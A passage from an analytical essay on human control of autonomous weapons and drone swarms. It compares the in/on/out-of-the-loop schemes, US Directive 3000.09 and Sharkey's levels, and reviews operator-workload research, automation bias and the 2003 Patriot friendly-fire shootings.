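Lockheed Martin was describing its own product and gave no failure rate. Both swarms also took part in the same American exercise, so the encounter was not between rivals who knew nothing of each other's software. The exercise does show that the automatic response in Altmann and Sauer's third step has now happened in practice, at least for launching and manoeuvring.

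### Whether a clash of drones would lead to war

Altmann and Sauer accept that small drones can do only limited damage, and put the payload of the smallest at a few hundred grams. But they argue that the choice of target matters more than the size of the explosive. A small explosive can kill a political leader or damage an antenna, a sensor or an air intake, and a threat to equipment that controls nuclear weapons would make both sides nervous even if an attack had little chance of success. Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers shows that quadcopters can threaten strategic forces. Still, most targets are not of this kind. If two swarms destroyed each other over open sea, both governments could probably treat it as an accident.

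Leaders would also still have to decide whether to go to war. The players in the CSIS games looked for ways to calm the crisis, and those who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities made more diplomatic approaches. This counts strongly against the idea that machines could take two countries from peace to war in seconds. It counts less against the more modest worry that leaders would have to respond to deaths they had not ordered, while the public demanded retaliation and nobody was yet sure which side's software had started the fighting.

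Automated defence might make a crisis calmer, because a commander who trusts the defences to stop a surprise attack has less reason to strike first. Altmann and Sauer cite proponents who say that machines could also wait longer before returning fire, since they have no instinct for self-preservation. CSIS adds that AI could reduce uncertainty about what a rival is doing, a common source of danger in a crisis.

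These benefits depend on the kind of defence. A gun that fires only at shells falling on its own base is no threat to forces that don't attack the base. A defensive swarm is harder to interpret because it flies out to meet the enemy, and its drones might be able to attack as well. Lockheed Martin advertises the software family that includes CARI for both offensive and defensive use. Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to favour the attacker, because a swarm can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once. If they are right, a commander who fears losing a swarm on the ground would be more tempted to use it early.

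The danger of accidental war could also give a state a reason to hold back even if its rival automates. If that danger cut the payoff of mutual automation from 2 to 0.5, the state would do better to keep human approval and receive 1. But if automating alone were still worth 4, each state would also be tempted to automate first and let its rival be the one to hold back.

After running a wargame about uncrewed craft in the South China Sea, the retired American submarine commander Tom Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refused to. He argued that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" by following rules it would probably program into them anyway. His argument is persuasive for rules about keeping a distance and avoiding collisions, which sacrifice little military advantage. Giving up automatic defence against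 an incoming swarm would sacrifice far more, and few commanders would do it unless their opponents did the same.

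## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

In the model of two rival states, each state either kept human approval for attacks or automated them, but real weapons allow more arrangements. Armed forces usually describe these by a person's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop" was using this language. It works fairly well for one person with one weapon. With a swarm, "in the loop" can describe both an officer who studied every target and one who pressed a single button for all of them.

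### The three positions

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons by how far people take part:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only with a human command.
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force without any human input.

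The armed drones of 2012 had a human in the loop because a person made the final decision to fire. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea tested on its border with the North, normally had one too. Its sensors detected people and alerted soldiers, who could speak to the person they saw and decide whether to shoot. However, the gun reportedly also had an automatic mode in which it needed no command to fire. The labels therefore describe how a weapon is used, and an operator may be able to change which label applies by switching modes.

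A person who monitors a weapon is on the loop only if they can also stop it; otherwise they are out of the loop. Germany's Mantis air-defence system could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a projectile about three kilometres away, and its operator only had to monitor it. Human Rights Watch found it unclear whether the operator could also override the system.

Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is on the loop but can do so little that the weapon is "effectively" out of the loop. It doesn't specify how few seconds, or how many weapons per person, would make supervision this limited.

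### The American categories

The US government issued its first policy on autonomous weapons two days after that report came out. The current version is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It has these categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended, once active, to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
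- An autonomous weapon can, once active, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class of targets, such as a model of tank, doesn't qualify. An operator selects a specific target group by ordering an attack on the six tanks in a certain column, but not by ordering an attack on any tank of that model in the valley.

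In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator decides which targets to engage, but software can find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach. A swarm could therefore divide the selected targets among its drones by auction, and reassign them after losing a drone, and still be semi-autonomous.

The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock onto a target only after launch. Operators can't be certain what the missile's sensor will find. The Department of Defense relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the sensor detects only the selected targets when it switches on. The missile might still hit a truck that drove into view at the wrong moment, but it would count as semi-autonomous even then.

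The 2012 edition referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 edition refers only to an "operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out the change but adds that the new edition defines an operator as a person. Deleting "human" therefore doesn't allow software to serve as the operator.

### Where the two schemes differ

The American terms roughly match the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a person in the loop, a supervised one has a person on the loop, and with any other autonomous weapon, people are out of the loop. Human Rights Watch compared the terms this way in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), but noted that the American term "autonomous" also covers supervised weapons. Its own term, "fully autonomous", covers them only if the supervision is nominal.

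In automatic mode, the Phalanx ship-defence gun selects and engages targets without further orders, so it fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch, which wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, doesn't count Phalanx as one. It calls Phalanx "automatic" because the gun carries out a programmed sequence in a structured environment. A government with Phalanx could therefore say that it has autonomous weapons but no fully autonomous ones.

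The schemes also differ on what the person must decide. Human Rights Watch requires a human command but doesn't specify what the command must cover. The American test is whether an operator selected the target. A person who launches a weapon to hunt for targets has given a command without selecting a target.

Poor supervision also makes weapons harder to classify. The Department of Defense classifies a weapon by its design, whereas Human Rights Watch considers how much supervision there really is. The American definition narrows this gap by requiring that operators be able to step in before unacceptable damage occurs, which rules out a stop button that works only after the damage. But the directive doesn't define how much damage is unacceptable, so two officers could classify the same weapon differently.

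In the United States, a weapon's classification has practical consequences because many autonomous weapons need a senior-level review that semi-autonomous ones do not. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a finer scale. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, lists five levels:

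1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

A person is in the loop at levels 1, 2 and 3, but Sharkey considers only level 1 ideal. He accepts level 2 if the person really does deliberate, and rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He has the same worry about level 2 when the software ranks its list, because a hurried operator may take the top entry. An army could therefore keep a promise to have a human in the loop while using level 3, which Sharkey wants to forbid.

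Sharkey's rejection of level 3 seems too sweeping. His own conditions for good control include awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack. An operator who receives one proposed target, clear video and ten minutes could meet these conditions better than one who has three seconds to choose from a list. Sharkey could reply that extra time helps less than it should, because people who receive a plausible answer tend to stop looking for others. Even so, who proposes the target seems to matter less than how much the operator knows about it and how long they have to decide.

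Level 4 of Sharkey's scale is the closest to "on the loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted the scale with what they called slight modifications. In their level 4, a supervisor can override the software and abort the attack, but they leave out Sharkey's mention of restricted time. Their version would therefore cover a supervisor with five minutes to intervene as well as one with half a second.

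Even past accidents are hard to classify. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and Sharkey blames the pressure on crews to veto attacks quickly, which would put them at level 4. Scharre, writing about Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in the same war, describes people as in the loop.

### Why a swarm does not fit

Sharkey's levels refer to "a target" in the singular, and all these terms are easiest to apply when each attack involves one weapon, one target and one decision. In a swarm, one approval may cover several targets, several drones may attack the same target, and the software may change which drone attacks after a person has approved the attack.

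An operator can also have different levels of control over drones in the same swarm. Suppose a swarm has ten drones. Six are circling while they wait for orders, and three are flying towards targets that the operator has approved. The tenth has lost contact and is still searching, with permission to attack whatever matches its target profile. The operator is in the loop for the first nine drones but out of the loop for the tenth, which may hit a civilian car.

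Human Rights Watch concluded in 2012 that a drone swarm could in practice be an out-of-the-loop weapon. In American tests that August, a single operator with a laptop and a military radio had commanded a swarm. The designers expected to keep a human on the loop, but many experts doubted that one person could oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft. The following year Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would have the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the Pentagon requires. The answer depends on how well people supervise several machines at once, which the definition of "on the loop" doesn't cover.

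The American idea of a specific target group goes further than the other schemes in dealing with several targets. But its examples are formations, whose members are usually close together and obviously belong together, while a swarm's targets might be three vehicles in three different streets.

### Four questions to ask instead

It is more informative to ask four things about each attack.

1. What does the person approve? It could be a single target, a group, an area in which the swarm may attack, or a whole mission. The broader the approval, the more of the selecting is left to software.
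2. When do they approve it? An approval seconds before the attack rests on fresh information, while one given at launch may be hours old.
3. What do they know at that point? They may have live video of the target, a symbol on a map, or only a general idea of what is in the area.
4. What happens if the link fails? The drone may give up, finish an attack that a person has already approved, or go on choosing targets.

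*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2021) takes as a basic premise that a person who presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising human control in any substantive sense. That person could still be in the loop by every definition above.

The 2012 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not, after losing its communications link, select and engage targets that no authorized operator had already selected. The drone could finish an attack on an approved target but not find a new one. The 2023 edition has a more general rule, under which a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended must end the engagement or get further input from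 an operator. A drone without a link can't get further input, so it would have to stop.

A drone that needs new approval for each attack can't start one after it loses its link to the operator, but a drone that attacks unless somebody stops it can still go ahead, and the operator can no longer stop it.

### Four weapons compared

Swarmer's operator usually has one scout drone and two bombers. The operator sets the zone where the drones look for enemy positions, orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, and can abort the mission. It is unclear whether software suggests any of these targets. If it does, the operator is choosing from a list, as at Sharkey's level 2.

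After the order, the software decides when each bomber attacks, based on its distance from the target, its battery and its remaining bombs. Each bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

The operator is in the loop for the first bomb, but the same approval covers the later ones, and by then the situation may have changed. If the target is a group of soldiers, the survivors of the first bomb may be wounded or trying to surrender, and international humanitarian law forbids attacking them in either case. The operator may see this in the video but be unable to stop the next bomb because of the one-minute gap between transmissions.

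Pasika gives the operator more room to decide, because its drones circle until they receive an order to strike targets the operator has identified. If the operator is unsure, or the link fails before the order, the drones have nothing to attack. The Straits Times does not report what the operator can see or what a drone does if the link fails after the order.

In January 2026 a drone chose its own target in a Swedish test by Scaleout Systems, an AI company, and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person only had to press a button to start the mission, and any further input was optional. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds.

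People had shaped the result in advance. РБК-Україна's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ*, a Ukrainian news report, explains that the software ranked the targets by preset priorities. Amir's (2026) *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. A pilot also stood by as a failsafe.

That pilot put a human on the loop in the test, provided the pilot could tell which vehicle the drone had chosen. At most two minutes passed between the end of the search and the end of the mission, which may well have been long enough to check the choice and stop the attack. But the drone didn't need communication to complete the mission. This makes the system resistant to jamming, which is one of its attractions, but it also means that if an enemy jammed the link, the drone would still attack and nobody could intervene.

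The Harpy, an older Israeli weapon, is a cross between a drone and a cruise missile. It flies by itself to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys a target with its warhead. A person decides where to send it, but may not know which radar it will attack. Human Rights Watch nevertheless listed it in 2012 among the weapons for which people still controlled decisions to use lethal force, presumably because a person decided to launch it.

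Under the American definition, "hostile radars" is a general class, so a Harpy that hunts for any radar in an area is an autonomous weapon. It might count as semi-autonomous if an operator had already located a particular radar and nothing else nearby was likely to attract the weapon. The American approach seems better here, because if the decision to launch were enough to put a person in the loop, almost every weapon that people launch would have a person in the loop.

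| Weapon | What a person approves | When | With what information | If the link fails | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Targets within a zone | During the mission, before the first bomb | Video from the scout | Not reported | In the loop, at least for the first bomb |
| Pasika | Targets the operator has identified | While the drones circle | Not reported | Before the order, no attack | In the loop |
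| Swedish test | A mission, with a map and priorities | Before the start | What planners knew beforehand | The drone can carry on | On the loop with a working link, otherwise out |
| Harpy, hunting | An area and a type of target | Before launch | What planners knew beforehand | The weapon can carry on | Out of the loop |

The table describes today's small swarms, and its first row might not hold for larger ones. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones and is preparing a test with 100. If the operator could transmit once a minute and each transmission carried one strike order, ordering strikes on 50 targets would take 50 minutes. The operator would be tempted to cover all 50 with a single order.

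### One approval for 50 targets

Suppose scouts have found 50 vehicles, and an officer can authorize attacks on all of them by pressing one button. Whether this counts as human control depends on what the officer did beforehand.

If the officer spent 8 seconds examining each vehicle, the work took six minutes and 40 seconds, and pressing the button simply issued 50 individual decisions together. If the vehicles form a single armoured column, a shorter look may be enough, since most of what the officer knows about the column applies to every vehicle in it. Commanders have long approved attacks on whole formations, and nobody expects an artillery officer to approve each shell. The Department of Defense would treat the column as a specific target group. In both cases the officer is fully in the loop.

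Now suppose the vehicles are scattered across a district and the officer looks at the list for 20 seconds. That leaves 0.4 seconds per vehicle, about as long as it takes to choose between two buttons. The attack still waits for a human command, so the officer is in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition, but that reveals almost nothing about the quality of the decision. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time for selecting a target, so the swarm could still qualify. Yet the officer's role is close to what Roff and Moyes refuse to call control.

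The label would be wrong if the officer had approved attacks on "up to 50 vehicles of this type in the district". The 50 would then be a limit on the number of attacks, and no person would have selected any of the vehicles. The swarm would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The officer would be on the loop if they could stop the attacks in time, and out of the loop if they couldn't. The screen might show the number 50 and a button in either case, so readers of a report that a human approved the strike couldn't tell whether the officer had approved specific vehicles or only a limit.

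A single approval can also make a decision feel more certain than it is. If the officer is 98% sure of each vehicle and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is about 36% (0.98^50). Approving the vehicles one by one at the same level of certainty wouldn't change this, but it would give the officer 50 occasions to notice something odd. Errors may not be independent, though, because software that mistakes a common farm vehicle for a rocket launcher may put a dozen of these farm vehicles on the list.

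The approval also gets older as the swarm works through the list. Ten drones that each need two minutes per target would take ten minutes to attack all 50 vehicles. By the end, some vehicles may have moved or have civilians beside them. The American company Auterion says that with its Nemyx software, drones attack in order of priority, and if one is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The swarm still keeps to the officer's list, but the handover can add further delay. An approval that expired after two minutes would at least force the officer to check the remaining targets again.

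### Two seconds to stop an attack

The second hard case is a swarm that selects a target, alerts a supervisor and attacks two seconds later unless the supervisor stops it. Those two seconds are the veto window. The swarm is formally on the loop because the supervisor can override it, but whether that holds in practice depends on whether the supervisor already has a reason to do so.

A supervisor who has just heard that a friendly helicopter is entering the area can stop the attack within two seconds. But people in the radar experiment needed 9 to 15 seconds to judge one object, so a supervisor who first sees the target when the two seconds begin can only stop the attack on instinct or let it happen.

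Signal delays may also shorten the window. CSIS reported delays of two to three seconds on Ukrainian drones, which would mean the alert reached the supervisor as the drone struck, or afterwards. If the supervisor could transmit only once a minute, as Swarmer's operator does, a two-second window starting at a random moment would contain a transmission in about one attack in 30.

In a swarm, several windows for stopping an attack can open at once. If 20 drones signal attacks at the same moment, the supervisor has a tenth of a second to judge each one. The supervisor may be able to stop all 20 together, but not to pick out the one that looks wrong. Stopping the whole defence because of one doubtful target would be a hard choice during an enemy attack.

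Existing defences give their operators this little time or less. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotic-warfare specialist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that the operator of C-RAM really has only a veto and must use it within half a second. A US Army publication instead describes the operator as certifying the target, which would put them in the loop, but Human Rights Watch says this would have to be almost instantaneous. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, receives a recommended response and must decide at once whether to give the command to fire.

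If Singer is right about C-RAM, its operator and Iron Dome's have similar amounts of time to act, though they are labelled differently. If they do nothing, C-RAM fires and Iron Dome does not. That default matters a great deal when the target might be a civilian car. Sharkey objects to level 4 partly because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which he believes undermines the law's presumptions in favour of protecting civilians. Firing by default is much easier to justify when the target is a rocket falling on a town.

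A supervisor with two seconds to intervene is on the loop only in a limited sense. They can decide whether the weapon should keep running, and may have had hours to think about that, but they have no real part in choosing the individual target. Human Rights Watch would have good grounds for calling the swarm effectively out of the loop. The Department of Defense could call it supervised only if the supervisor could step in before unacceptable damage occurred, which is more plausible for a gun on a ship than for drones above a street.

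A defender may have no more than two seconds to respond to an attack detected late. When drones attack targets on the ground, such a short window is more often a design choice. The software could display its chosen target earlier in the approach. The drone could also circle until the supervisor answered, as Pasika's drones do, so that the attack would not go ahead without approval.

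## What people can do when they supervise many drones

A supervisor with two seconds to stop an attack has almost no say in the choice of target. Most people supervising a swarm would have longer, but they would also have many drones to watch. They are called "on the loop" because they have the authority to step in, whether or not they can keep up. Since the early 2000s, roboticists have been trying to estimate how many machines one person can manage, mostly for civilian robots.

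### The fan-out estimate

"Fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. It depends on two quantities. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it works acceptably without anyone's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it right again. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots to times of this kind, and the usual estimate is:

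fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While it works, the operator can attend to six other robots for 10 seconds each, so one person can manage seven.

That assumes the operator notices every problem immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time drones spend waiting for the operator. Course slides from MIT list three kinds of wait: while the operator solves a drone's problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator has not yet responded to a new situation. Counting these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. That would reduce the seven robots in the example to two. Even in a highly automated system, where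 the operator stepped in only for exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%, which would leave four.

Other researchers have found the estimate too cautious. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports, from mathematics and simulations, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out predicts. Its size also depends on the order in which the operator attends to the robots and on how much the two times vary. Both results could be right, since attending to robots in a good order reduces waiting but doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed a problem. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a newer model that they say is more accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, think a universal limit is impractical because the number varies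 so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

The formula counts the operator's time separately for each robot, so it doesn't apply to commands given to a whole group. An order to search a district might take 10 seconds to give whether 10 drones carry it out or 100, because the swarm's software divides the work.

The same limit applies to judgments about individual targets. Suppose each of 100 drones finds one possible target every ten minutes, and the operator needs 12 seconds to judge each one, the figure that fitted the volunteers who labelled objects as hostile or harmless. The operator would need 20 minutes to judge the 100 targets, but another 100 would arrive after ten. With a neglect time of 600 seconds and an interaction time of 12 seconds, fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 51. If each drone found a target every two minutes, fan-out would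 be 11.

The operator in this example could easily send out all 100 drones, but couldn't look at everything they found. At 12 seconds per target, the operator can look at no more than five targets a minute, however many drones are searching, and that leaves no time for anything else.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

The best evidence about real swarms comes from OFFSET, a program run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The researchers measured the workload of two commanders during the program's final field exercise in November 2021, mostly at a US Army training site built to resemble a town.

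The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. The swarm consisted of small drones and wheeled robots. In many cases the commander ordered a task, such as surveying a building, and software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. In a press release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. During one two-hour shift, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

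Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a workload score out of 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Across twelve shifts, about 3% of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) showed overload. It occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

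Some stretches were worse than the average. On the day important visitors came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest spell of overload came a day later, when the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to a few dozen simulated vehicles at most, far fewer than usual. That overload came from equipment trouble. An enemy who jams a swarm's radio links would cause similar trouble.

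Both commanders said that choosing particular vehicles for a task added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the automatic allocation. This commander once had to pick simulated drones out of a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The work became hard when each choice mattered separately, which fits the distinction between group orders and individual judgments.

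The same commander described a period when position data arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said, but the team kept giving orders. With that delay, an armed swarm could finish an attack before its supervisor saw any of it.

Some features of the study probably made supervision look easier than it would be for an ordinary soldier. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of a different task, even though much of a supervisor's work is watching.

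More importantly, nobody made a lethal decision. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and explosives, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table, so the commander never had to decide from a blurred picture whether a person was a fighter. The robots "neutralized" enemies by Bluetooth.

The developers had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was little use outdoors because the images were poor, radio capacity was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would increase the commander's workload. An operator who has to recognize targets would need those feeds, or some other way to check what the software found. OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 robots, but it didn't test whether that person could responsibly approve their attacks.

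### What supervisors stop noticing

A supervisor can complete a mission without knowing much about the individual drones. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six experienced pilots, who supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each pilot flew seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers froze the simulation three times per mission, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

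| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (1 is best) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload as rated by the pilots (out of 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row is the average per drone multiplied by the number of drones. Going from 5 drones to 10 nearly doubled the work done, but pilots' awareness of the drones fell by more than a quarter. If only output mattered, every pilot would be given 15. There were only six pilots and their scores varied widely, so the exact figures may not hold, but the pilots described the same problem. One said of controlling drones by hand in a fleet of 15, "just let it go; it will be easier that way." Another would be comfortable with five in the real world and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

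With larger fleets, the pilots switched to handling exceptions, leaving the drones alone until an alert sounded. This is sensible when a drone loses its satellite signal, because its software can detect and report the loss. But software that mistakes a school bus for a military truck doesn't detect its own mistake, so a supervisor who waits for alerts may miss the errors that matter most in targeting.

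Losing drones may not immediately reduce a supervisor's workload. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and then rate their workload. When a clip showed slightly fewer drones than the one before, people tended to report a higher workload than when both clips showed the smaller number. Their accuracy hardly changed. The difference in workload disappeared after large reductions, perhaps because people started afresh.

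These effects were modest and the task was very simple. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most such monitoring. But a swarm in combat would lose drones a few at a time, and commanders shouldn't assume that someone supervising the remaining 16 drones is as fresh as someone who started with 16.

### Accepting what the machine proposes

A supervisor with plenty of time may still approve a bad target because of automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants without a computer aid did better on the monitoring task than those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

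A swarm's supervisor could overlook a civilian vehicle because the software hadn't flagged it, or approve an attack on a vehicle that the video shows to be civilian. Requiring the supervisor's approval before an attack gives some protection against the second error, if the supervisor looks at the video, but very little against the first.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as competent or well tested.

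If soldiers behave similarly, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more. But the researchers surveyed members of the public, whose answers put no lives at risk, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways. The experiment is better evidence that trust varies with experience than that any particular course would correct misplaced trust.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

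The British military inquiry into the loss of a Tornado jet describes how a trained American Patriot air-defence crew, with a person deciding whether to fire, killed two airmen from their own side. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot battery detected it as it began to descend.

The Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's flight path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The descending Tornado met those criteria, which were very broad because the designers had based them on missiles from around the world. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but their screen now showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

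The system sent the Tornado an electronic query to find out whether it was friendly. The Tornado didn't respond, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The system's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the aircraft.

The inquiry found other causes. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft coming home. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

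The crew had a minute to decide, and volunteers needed at most 15 seconds to judge an object on a radar screen, so extra seconds alone might not have saved the Tornado. The symbol showed the crew the computer's conclusion, and the lack of a reply to the query seemed to confirm it. They could approve or refuse the shot, but they had hardly any independent evidence to check whether the computer was right.

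It seems unfair to say that the crew should simply have been more sceptical, because waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. People could have made that change before the war, when there was no hurry.

On 2 April another Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It reported that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

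### Better displays, training and workload alerts

Supporters of supervised swarms can fairly reply that the Patriot crews had old displays and poor information, and that designers can do better. Some improvements have measurable effects. In Cummings and Mitchell's results, operators who only had to handle exceptions lost little more than half as much capacity to waiting as operators in the worst case did. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* describes simulations in which a better rule for choosing which robot to help next let the team survey its area much faster than helping robots in the order their requests arrived.

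Operators also did better when robots could request attention, according to *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, but they did worse when shown one request at a time than when shown the whole queue. An operator approving a swarm's targets might also do better with the full list than with single prompts, because they could see when the software had proposed the same odd-looking vehicle a dozen times.

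Most of these experiments measured how much work the robots did, which is a poor guide to how well people would make targeting decisions. A rule that puts the quickest jobs first keeps more robots busy, but in targeting it would leave the hardest targets until last, when the operator is tired or the time to decide has nearly run out.

Practice seems to help, though OFFSET gives only weak evidence of how much. One commander's workload fell after the visitors' day, which the commander credited to new tools, growing familiarity and relief that the visitors had gone. The other commander's workload fell only slightly. On the last shift the two shared command, each taking half of the team's area. The one wearing sensors was never overloaded. The other, whose workload nobody measured, felt busier because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing. A second supervisor therefore helps,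 but probably doesn't double the number of targets that people can judge.

Sensors like those in OFFSET could also warn when a supervisor has too much to do. Adams and colleagues cite a laboratory system that changed how much it did by itself according to the person's estimated workload, and improved performance on the task. In their OFFSET work, however, stress seems to have raised the commander's heart and breathing rates, so the software overestimated how hard the commander was working physically. Fear might therefore trigger a warning even when a supervisor has only one target to judge.

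The system's response to the warning matters more. If the software starts judging the targets itself, the supervisor's workload falls, but human supervision ends just when there are the most targets to check. If the drones hold their attacks until the supervisor catches up, the supervisor stays in control but the swarm slows down. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly about swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) recommends judging such systems by whether they preserve the operator's capacity for moral judgment, as well as by their performance.

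A workload alert also can't detect misplaced confidence. The Patriot crew had one clear symbol on the screen and a plausible reason to fire, so they may not have felt overloaded.

### Blame for a system nobody could control

When an attack goes wrong, investigators will look for the person who could have stopped it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame even when they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

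A supervisor with a two-second veto is in this position. The log would record that the software announced its target, the stop button worked and nobody pressed it. It might not record that 19 other drones had announced targets at the same moment. The officer who assigned one person to 20 drones, and the engineers who chose the two seconds, would be much harder to identify from the log.

Longo describes how organizations can create this situation while trying to prevent it. They turn a principle such as human control into procedures, which become on-screen prompts that the operator has to confirm. The operator remains formally responsible but may lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. The confirmations then serve more as evidence against the operator than as protection for people on the ground.

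This doesn't excuse every operator. One who had clear video and five minutes to study it, and still approved an attack on an obvious ambulance, deserves blame whatever the software recommended. How the law divides responsibility is a separate matter, but a fair investigation would need to establish at least how many targets the supervisor was handling, what the screen showed and how long they had to act.

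The Tornado inquiry did much of this. It examined the crew's decision, the computer's criteria, the training, the missing communications equipment and the aircraft's failure to identify itself. Most of those problems existed before the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen, and the crew could have fixed few of them in the minute they had.

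## What makes human control meaningful

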